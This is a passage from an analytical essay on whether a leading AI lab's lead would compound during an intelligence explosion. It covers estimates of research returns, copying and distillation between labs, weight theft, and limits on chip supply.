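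When r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially in both laboratories, and the leader's grows 9.5 percent faster. The ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's therefore grows without limit, but it doubles only once for every ten and a half doublings of the follower's software. If the follower's software doubles every year, the ratio takes more than a decade to double. Over three years, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 20 percent to 46 percent. The generous calculation in the argument for compounding put it at 60 percent because it counted the leader's gains from better software but ignored that new ideas become harder to find.

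When r is above 1, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time that is inversely proportional to C^λ. The follower therefore takes 1.095 times as long as the leader to get there. If r is 2 and the follower's first doubling takes a month, the leader's software reaches infinity after 11 months and the follower's after 12. As the leader approaches that point, the ratio of its software level to the follower's grows without limit.

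Ord treats the prediction of infinitely good software as a sign that the model must stop applying at some earlier point. The table therefore gives the ratio of the laboratories' software levels when the leader's software has improved by each of several finite amounts, along with the limit of that ratio.

| Returns to research, r | Leader's software up 10 times | Up 1,000 times | Up 1 million times | Limit |
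|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 3.3 | None |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 15 | None |

The threshold at r = 1 determines what happens in the very long run, but it makes little difference before then. When the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, it is 1.7 times as good as the follower's if r is just below 1, and 1.8 times as good if r is exactly 1. Even at r = 2, it is only 2.5 times as good. An explosion would produce an enormous gap between these two laboratories only if software could improve by many orders of magnitude before it reached a ceiling. At a ceiling, the leader would stop improving and the follower would catch up in software, leaving the leader with its original 20 percent advantage in chips.

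How abrupt an explosion is also depends on αλ as well as r. Each doubling takes 2^(−m) times as long as the one before, where m depends on both. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 63 percent as long as the last. In the growth law, this corresponds to r = 3 with α and λ both equal to 1, meaning no duplication and no need for experiments. If α and λ were each one half and r were still 3, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last.

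In the abrupt case, the leader runs away about 68 days after the start, and a follower with a sixth fewer chips does so after about 81. This lag of about two weeks is shorter than in the gentler explosion above, but the follower is further behind when the leader reaches any given level. On the leader's final day, the follower's software has improved only about 15-fold since the start, whereas in the gentler explosion it would have improved about 300-million-fold. A faster explosion therefore shortens the lag but makes each week of it matter much more. Ord similarly argues that recursive self-improvement in general would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

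### When the gap is in performance

The ratio of the two labs' software levels can grow without widening the gap in what their AI systems can do. Suppose that on some test the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in effective compute. At r = 0.5, the leader's advantage in effective compute approaches 1.44 × 1.2, or about 1.7, and its systems make about 15 percent fewer errors than the follower's. If the follower's systems get 40 percent of the questions wrong, the leader's get 34 percent wrong, a difference of six points, but the difference is only about 0.6 points once the follower's error rate falls to 4 percent.

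*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) finds this pattern for a much larger inequality. It compares a developer whose compute budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000 on training. The gap in their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, grows at first and later shrinks. The rich developer gains less from each further increase in compute, while both benefit from shared progress in algorithms and hardware. The result does not apply directly to the two labs here because they share no progress, but diminishing returns to compute would affect them too.

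According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), whether a gap shrinks depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper bound, the labs eventually converge because both approach the bound. The length of task that a system can complete has no obvious bound, and a leader may keep pulling away on that measure. Unbounded measures probably matter more to whether a lead is decisive, because rivals compete on problems that neither has solved, not only on ones that both find easy.

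### Where chips buy less lead

The 8.7 percent rule holds only if 20 percent more chips provide 20 percent more of everything research needs. This condition could fail in at least three ways.

If experiments have to grow with a lab's models, the leader's extra chips increase only the number of its researchers. With α and λ at one half, its speed advantage falls from 9.5 percent to 4.7 percent, and the follower trails by 4.5 percent of elapsed time, or a little over two weeks after a year. If extra researchers were useless without more of these large experiments, the software lag would disappear, though the leader could still train larger models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found near-zero substitution for this version of the bottleneck, in which experiments grow with the models, so the dispute over experiments does affect the lag in this case.

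Some research tasks may still require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research capacity as growing in the long run at the lower of two rates. One is the growth of effective compute, which supplies more AI labor, and the other depends on how quickly more capable AI takes over the tasks that only people can do. If better software only lets a laboratory run more copies of the same AI on the same chips, the laboratory soon has too much labor for some tasks and too little for others. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both counts. Where the shortage of people is the limit, two laboratories with equal staffs would advance at more similar speeds than one would expect from their chips.

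The third exception is waiting time. A laboratory must train a new model before it can help with research, and frontier training runs have lasted months. Ord calls the time for one cycle of AI improving AI the *generation time*, and shows that software capability cannot grow without limit by a definite date unless this time shrinks toward zero. If the generation time stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger improvement than the last.

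If generation time is fixed, extra chips would let the leader improve more in each generation, but not fit more generations into a year. With r above 1, the follower's lag would then settle at a roughly constant number of generations instead of growing, while the gap in software kept widening. A leader could avoid this limit by training faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, a laboratory with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make its runs a third as long and still give its models ten times the effective training compute. They expect developers to choose shorter runs during an explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

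### Estimating r from the history of software

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software efficiency doubled three times while total research doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Their best evidence is from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

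Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms as a whole, the figure is about 4, because the median class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate is especially uncertain. Davidson's earlier estimate for graphics chips was about 5.

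These studies measure how much less computation a program needs to do the same thing. They leave out much of what developers do to a language model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They also leave out most new abilities, which have made AI useful in ways that more efficient versions of old systems would not have. Eth and Davidson think each omission could double r and settle on a rough range of 1 to 4.

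They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress relied on growing compute. More chips allowed more and larger experiments, and each increase in scale let researchers try algorithms they couldn't try before. With a fixed number of chips, a lab would have to keep searching at a scale it had already explored.

The final range for r covers every row of the table. At its lower end, the leader's software never becomes more than 1.44 times as good as the follower's, while at its upper end the ratio has no limit. r must also fall eventually, because software on fixed chips has some physical maximum, where r would be zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this maximum lies just above human ability. But an r that starts at 2 and declines would make the gap widen quickly at first and then more slowly, so even a high current estimate doesn't establish that the lead would compound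 without limit.

### The adjustment for experiments

Data from a single company can account for compute more directly. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. About two thirds of research spending went to compute. If that share reflects how much compute contributes, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and software efficiency doubled about 0.96 times for each doubling of effort.

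With compute fixed, better software can increase only the labor input, which accounts for the remaining third. The returns that matter for a software explosion are then a third of 0.96, or about 0.32. Varying compute's share within a plausible range gives results from about 0.23 to 0.40. The same adjustment lowers the estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning to around 0.5. On these figures, no software explosion occurs, and the leader's software levels off at about 1.3 times the quality of the follower's.

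This calculation differs from Eth and Davidson's mainly because, before adjusting for compute, they allow for gains from later training and new abilities, which together could multiply r by four. Multiplying 0.32 by four gives nearly 1.3, so whether r is above 1 depends largely on improvements that nobody has measured well. The compute adjustments differ less than they appear to, since this calculation divides returns by three and theirs divides by two.

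Two further objections raise the estimate of r. First, OpenAI builds on research from universities and other companies, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. If the total effort behind OpenAI's progress grew more slowly than its own budget, each unit of effort achieved more. Second, if each efficiency gain let a lab run proportionally more useful experiments, better software would feed back through compute as well as labor, and r would return to about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

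The adjustment assumes that labor's share of research stays constant. If researchers and experiments are complements, that share shrinks as labor becomes more abundant, which lowers r. In the earlier case with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, labor's share falls from one half to one fifth by the time there are a thousand times as many researchers. An r that began at 2 would fall below 1 at about 240 times as many researchers and reach 0.8 at a thousand times.

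Economists also designed this kind of growth law for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. It sets no firm limit on how much work can happen at once, so under this law a sudden millionfold increase in researchers would produce almost instant progress, even though real experiments take time. The law can also understate progress, because it treats the quality of researchers as fixed. Ord therefore regards models that cover only efficiency as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

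*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though it bases this on limited data and simple models. It finds the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. This reading is fair, since most direct estimates of returns to labor are above 1, but the adjustment for fixed compute is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

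### Naam's objections

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2. The leader's software would then settle 4 to 10 percent ahead of the follower's, a smaller lead than it has in chips. Naam still expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He also acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his estimate.

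In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarizes four arguments for this view. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in AI ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Continued acceleration would need exponentially more money and compute. Finally, Naam, writing in September 2026, saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

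The first argument is about how soon laboratories will reach the automation threshold, but r describes what happens after that, so feedback could still be strong even after a long delay. In a follow-up post that Smith mentions, Naam also argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which bears more directly on r. If a million agents mostly duplicate each other's work, λ is low, which reduces both the feedback and the lead that extra chips provide.

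Every model in this debate has diminishing returns, including those that produce explosions. In the toy model's fast case, each doubling takes 50 percent more papers than the last. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research labor grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The need for exponentially growing resources doesn't settle the outcome either, because an automated laboratory gets much of its growing labor supply from better software. The argument that resource needs will limit growth is strongest for resources that software cannot provide, such as chips for experiments, but in that case it is the same as the compute bottleneck argument.

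Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more resources. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their result makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but by itself it shows only that β is above zero.

The claim that progress has not accelerated now looks weakest, because METR estimated in its November assessment that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times, still an acceleration, when the analysis includes other companies' models. Smith points out that the estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index instead of the public one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment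 as finding no diminishing returns strong enough to stop the pace from rising further, and suggests that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

However, acceleration before the threshold does not show that r is above 1. When AI takes over work that people used to do, it adds labor, so research speeds up whatever the value of r. The speed-up would continue while automation spread through the laboratory. Once automation was complete and chips stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow down if r were 0.5 but keep speeding up if r were 2. METR's evidence comes from a laboratory that is still automating and adding chips, so it is compatible with either outcome.

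The evidence makes Naam's lowest figures harder to accept. If AI already accounts for most of a doubling in pace, as METR tentatively estimates, it has a considerable effect on research even before full automation. The feedback loop could still be weak if ideas are quickly getting harder to find or if other inputs account for more of the speedup. Staff at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence.

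Patel offers another reply to the argument from diminishing returns. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went quickly from unreliable arithmetic to solving major open problems. He attributes their success to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields, and expects the same qualities to uncover many easy gains in AI research. If he is right, historical estimates based on human researchers overstate how hard the next ideas will be for AI. But these easy gains would run out too, so they would raise r for a while without showing that it stays above 1.

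### Experiments that could narrow the range

More statistical analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the value of r. Paper counts and staff numbers miss much of the research that goes into a model, and compute, staff and software have all grown together. Experiments could separate their effects. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its software. This would show how far additional thinking can make up for less compute, which is close to a direct estimate of α. Another experiment could test whether methods developed in small models also work in much larger ones. If they usually do, a shortage of large experiments matters less.

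A third line of research would measure how much progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Heavy dependence on data might weaken the feedback, because an AI system doing research cannot always produce new information about the world by thinking. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes such a study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement than model design did in pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

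Patel thinks this is compatible with rapid automation. Most of the gain came from better ways of filtering existing text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers developed without expertise in other subjects. An AI that could replace those researchers could presumably continue their work. The study covers only pre-training, so it is weaker evidence about the later training that gives models specialized skills, where new data may require experts or contact with the outside world.

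Patel estimates that the study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. Testing whether methods still work at the frontier would cost far more, and only the leading developers have enough chips to do it. These developers also have a reason to keep the results private. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

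## How copying and shared knowledge close gaps

Anthropic wants to keep such information private because developers learn a great deal from one another. The two laboratories in the growth law learned nothing from each other, so the leader kept all the benefit of its faster research. A real follower can work out how the leader got a result, hire people who know, train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's files. *Diffusion* is the spread of methods and abilities by any of these routes. The third premise, that the leader's gains stay private, holds only if diffusion is slow compared with the leader's progress.

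### Rebuilding a known result

A follower saves effort just by learning that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others put a lot of effort into repeating it, knowing that it can work.

A small academic team reproduced most of the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without seeing DeepMind's paper. The team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. It knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. On proteins from a standard competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold probably took about half as much computation to train.

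Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread in a similar way. Within months of OpenAI announcing the first one, o1, several developers had released their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. That gap would understate OpenAI's head start, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

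A follower that knows how to build a model still has to train it. If a training run takes three months, a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would finish three months later, and the leader would have made further progress by then. The follower also has to test its guesses about the method. MiniMax and Z.ai spend several times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the work.

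### What staff take with them

Researchers know many things that never appear in a paper, such as which promising ideas failed. Economists have found that companies gain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from more advanced rivals, which *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) calls "learning by hiring." *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI staff moving among 16,000 American companies. The productivity gains that spread with these staff were two to three times as large as those that spread with other IT workers. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so the study is better evidence that AI knowledge moves with people than that it moves quickly between frontier laboratories.

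The law does little to stop workers from taking what they know to a competitor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that trade secret law does not cover the general knowledge and skill that workers take from one employer to the next. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information. The judge dismissed the suit in February because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She dismissed an amended version in June, reasoning that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal secrets (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

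Staff moves do not always favor the follower. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies, but Epoch AI points out that others move the opposite way and that the richest laboratories can pay the most for the best people. This matters less in the running example, where both laboratories can afford to hire from each other. Knowledge also tends to spread among companies in the same region, which probably helps the large laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area more than distant competitors.

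### Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In *distillation*, a developer has a strong model answer questions or carry out tasks, then trains its own model on the results. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found this and other cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

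Distillation needs fairly little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into a set of smaller models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 97 percent for R1. But it scored only 34 percent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72 percent for R1. Distillation evidently copies some narrow skills much better than broad knowledge.

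Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation could reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. Some of the apparent reduction may come from models that do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Distillation also cannot easily replace reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason in many kinds of task, so a follower still needs the equipment and compute to do its own reinforcement learning.

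Developers now distill their rivals' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy group SCSP, describes a later campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to operators linked to Alibaba. All these counts are Anthropic's own. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September.

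American developers also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). This case is closer to the running example than the Chinese cases because both companies are large American laboratories.

People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main factor. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate a developer's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

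Leading labs are trying to make distillation harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI also hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, which would make especially useful training data. Anthropic caught the Chinese lab DeepSeek seeking this kind of data by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

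### Theft

Theft could give a follower more than any of these methods. Intruders who broke into OpenAI's systems in 2023 obtained details of its AI development, and such details can save a follower many experiments. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would save it the training run as well, because the weights are files and the follower could use them to run the model on its own chips.

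In the running example, such a theft would close the software gap immediately. The leader would have to rebuild its lead as slowly as it first built it, and a year later the follower would be about a month behind. But the follower might not know how the leader had trained the model, so it could use the stolen model before it could train a better one. An American laboratory that stole from another would risk prosecution, so a government-backed developer is the more likely thief.

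### From a tenfold gap to 20 percent

Epoch AI tentatively concluded that all the legal ways of copying, taken together, shrink a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but do not close it. It saw no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster than those with more. It expected copied methods to help both sides, and distillation to give more help to the side with less compute.

The follower in the running example needs a much smaller saving, but it would also get less from copying. Copying helps a follower reach a level the leader has already reached. A company with a tenth of the compute may be many months behind, so it can learn a lot from the much better models its rivals sell. The follower in the example is only a month behind after a year, so it can learn little from anything the leader has released.

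Copying also has to be quick to help such a close follower. If a method takes three months to copy, a follower that would have found it on its own within a month gains nothing. By the 8.7 percent rule, copying that takes three months would not help the follower until nearly three years after the start, when it falls three months behind. Copying that takes two weeks would start to help after about five months. Between near-equals, hiring and gossip may therefore matter more than distillation.

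This reasoning assumes that both laboratories make the same discoveries in the same order. If they make different ones, each can learn from the other from the start. Suppose the leader makes 9.5 percent more discoveries than the follower, none of them overlap, and each laboratory quickly learns half of what the other finds. For every 100 discoveries the follower makes, it learns about 55 from the leader, while the leader makes 109.5 and learns 50 from the follower. The leader's advantage in speed falls from 9.5 percent to about 3 percent.

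The same sharing would help a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, but not enough for it to keep pace. With λ at one half, the leader would make 3.2 times as many discoveries, and after sharing it would still advance 1.4 times as fast. Two-way copying therefore favors the laboratory that makes fewer discoveries, even though both copy the same proportion of each other's discoveries. Leaders do copy from followers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

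### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Recursive improvement could make a single copy much more valuable, because a follower that obtains the leader's latest AI research system doesn't have to build the earlier versions. If the leader sells access to that system, a follower could use it to build the next one, and might even finish before the leader. On this argument, recursive improvement would let rivals share the leader's gains rather than make its lead permanent.

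But these rented researchers would run on the leader's chips. Renting 25,000 of them, as many as the follower can run on its own chips, would take 25 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to run that many researchers for a little over an hour. A follower can gather training data through fake accounts, but it could hardly rent a whole research staff without the leader noticing. The leader could then refuse, raise the price or limit how much any customer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict customers from using their models' output to develop competing systems.

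A follower would have a much better chance of catching up if it could download or steal a model's weights, because it could then run the model on its own chips.

The leader can also keep its best models to itself. It could instead sell weaker general models, models that are good at only one kind of work, or products that its AI has made. Withholding a model loses revenue that the leader needs to buy next year's chips, but how much it loses depends on what competitors are selling. If the follower's best model is a month behind, the leader can hold back about a month of progress and still sell the best product. A larger lead lets it hold back more, so a lead gets easier to protect as it grows. A small lead lets it hide only a little, though rivals also have little to copy.

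There is clear evidence that AI developers used AI heavily in their own research in 2026. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of the people he met at frontier laboratories coded entirely through AI systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarizes an account from inside OpenAI that describes a similar change among its research staff that year.

There is weaker evidence that developers delay releases to keep models from competitors. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since 2024. Meta, which once championed open models, planned in early 2026 to release its next generation closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Keeping a model closed prevents outsiders from downloading it, but customers can still use it and rivals can still distill it. These decisions also have ordinary commercial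 explanations. Even so, MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that rivals start learning from a model very soon after it goes on sale. A leader that wants to keep its gains private therefore has to protect them mainly before release.

### A model of copying

The economist Li Gan combines all forms of copying into a single term in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model describes two countries, but the same equations can describe two laboratories. The leader advances at speed ν, and the follower's own research advances at speed a. Each month the follower also closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap, G, that remains:

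follower's speed = a + δ × G

Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the follower's own research by 0.9, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. If they start level, the follower has nothing to copy and loses 0.1 units in the first month. By the time the gap is 0.5 units, copying gives the follower another 0.05 a month, so the gap grows half as fast. At 1 unit, copying makes up the whole difference in speed and the gap stops growing. In general:

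settled gap = (ν − a)/δ

In this model, the follower can never overtake the leader by copying alone, because copying helps less as the gap closes. The follower gets ahead only if the leader's progress becomes slower than the follower's own research.

The settled gap grows with the leader's pace. If automation makes both laboratories' research ten times as fast, the leader advances 10 units a month and the follower advances 9 through its own research. δ is still a tenth but there is more to copy each month, so the gap settles at 10 units instead of 1. The follower is still one month behind, because the leader now covers 10 units in a month. Copying at a steady rate therefore limits how many months the follower falls behind, but not how much progress the leader makes in those months.

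### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's numbers describe a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped completely. Gan assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, then calculates how much copying would produce them. If the leader stopped, the follower would copy less as it caught up and would depend on its own research to close the rest of the gap. A follower that needs 12 months to close a six-month lag must therefore do little research of its own and copy a great deal.

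In the fitted model, the follower closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and copying supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured either figure. In a simpler version with constant speeds, copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the assumed lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The six-month lag is at least close to the average of seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 12-month figure has no such support because no leader has ever stopped and waited for a follower.

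The fitted follower also differs greatly from the one in the running example. Its own research is only as productive as the leader's would be if the leader had 1.7 percent of its compute, so it has to copy to keep up. A follower with half the leader's compute could stay six months behind without copying, because compute in the model doubles every six months. Even if 10.6 percent is right for two countries, it may be wrong for two rich laboratories in the same city. They can easily hire from each other, which would raise the figure, but they also have more reason to keep secrets from each other.

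### Copying in the running example

If we use Gan's δ anyway, the lag in the running example settles at 0.087 divided by 0.106, or 0.82 months (about 25 days). The follower's own research runs at 91.3 percent of the leader's speed, and the lag stops growing when copying makes up the other 8.7 percent. Without copying, the follower would be 25 days behind after nine and a half months, and the lag would keep growing.

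The table applies this to software when r is 1, meaning that software quality doubles at a steady rate. The gap here is the number of doublings between the two laboratories, and each entry is the resulting ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's.

| Leader's software doubles every | 5.3% of gap copied a month | 10.6% | 21.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
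| 3 months | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 1 month | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Copying makes each of these ratios level off instead of growing without limit, so at r = 1 the strongest form of compounding does not occur, even if the follower copies slowly.

If r is above 1, progress speeds up and the gap never settles at a constant size. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the leader is advancing about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Suppose the two laboratories in the running example start this scenario level and their compute doubles every six months. With δ at 10.6 percent, the follower is about two weeks behind at both 12 and 18 months, but the capability gap grows more than sixfold between those dates. Without copying, the follower would end about a month behind, so copying halves its lag in this case but doesn't stop the capability gap from widening.

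### Would copying speed up too?

These results assume that δ stays the same while research gets faster. If δ rose tenfold along with the leader's pace, the settled gap would not grow, and the lag would shrink from 25 days to 2.5. Automation therefore widens the settled gap only to the extent that research speeds up more than copying does.

Automated research would speed up some kinds of copying. Reconstructing a rival's method is research, and a follower with thousands of automated researchers could test many guesses about it at once. These researchers could also read everything that rivals publish and examine every model that rivals release. Other steps would take as long as before. The follower would still need to train a model after learning how, and it could not start distilling a model that the leader had not released. If the whole process never took less than three months, copying could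 not help a follower that was less than three months behind. Those three months would represent more progress if software improved faster.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. AI systems that do research do not change employers or talk to friends at other companies, and their developer can monitor everything they write and erase what they remember. If a small group of people directed thousands of these systems, few employees would know enough to be worth hiring away. The leader's discoveries, and the systems that made them, could still be stolen, since both would exist as files. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and a company that raises money from investors has to tell them something about what it can do. But a rival that learns only that the leader has made a breakthrough still has to work out how the leader did it.

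Strong copying would make the leader try less hard, because a company gains less from research that its rivals can use for free. Gan considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its discoveries at once and all of them work from one shared frontier. No laboratory can then get ahead by moving faster, and each bears the full danger that its research adds. Three competing laboratories that would have rushed through the 18-month scenario instead take 69 months, as they would have if they had chosen their pace together. Real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so this is a limit rather than a forecast. Even with a completely shared frontier, one laboratory would still have 1.2 times as many chips as the other and could run 1.2 times as many copies of the same AI.

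## Whether a lead can buy more chips when supply is shared

The advantage from having extra chips matters only while the leader keeps them. The fourth premise of the argument for compounding is that the lead in compute lasts or grows. People usually expect this because better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. But the leading developers all depend on the same few suppliers, which cannot keep up with demand.

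### One supply chain

Making an AI chip takes several companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips that American developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with processes such as 3nm and 2nm. It then packages many of the chips using a method called CoWoS, which mounts a processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only a few companies make this memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

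*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its packaging were in short supply in September. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had already said in June that customer demand "has outstripped what we can supply", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). In response, TSMC planned to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and it expected its revenue to rise about 44 percent, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's third-quarter earnings call.

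Packaging capacity is growing quickly, but more slowly than the leading laboratories have been adding compute. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, which is growth of roughly 40 percent a year. Newer chips also provide more computing power per wafer, but even if that rose by a third every year, annual output would not quite double. By comparison, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and the world's stock roughly tripled.

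Memory may run short sooner. High-bandwidth memory uses stacked DRAM chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a mid-2026 essay in the Second Thoughts newsletter, cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use most of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69 percent of it in 2027. Chipmakers have so far met much of the demand from AI by switching production away from phones and computers, but they have less left to switch as AI's share grows.

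### Months for software, years for factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares how long different ways AI could improve itself would take. A laboratory needs about three months to train a leading model, and less to fine-tune one. A better chip design takes many months to reach data centers, because manufacturers have to adapt their factories and then produce the new chips in large numbers. Building more factories takes years.

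According to the industry site SemiWiki, Wei told analysts that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and that another one to two years follow. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October. It announced one more 3nm factory in Taiwan, which it expects to reach volume production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona factory is finished and workers are installing equipment. That factory should start in the third quarter of 2027. Expanding packaging is faster, but the equipment alone takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

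Suppose the leader in the running example crosses the automation threshold and pays for a new factory the same day. It would wait at least three years for a large supply of chips. If its software doubled every six months, it would improve 64-fold in three years. Meanwhile, the world's chip supply would depend almost entirely on factories that TSMC and others had started before anyone knew who would lead.

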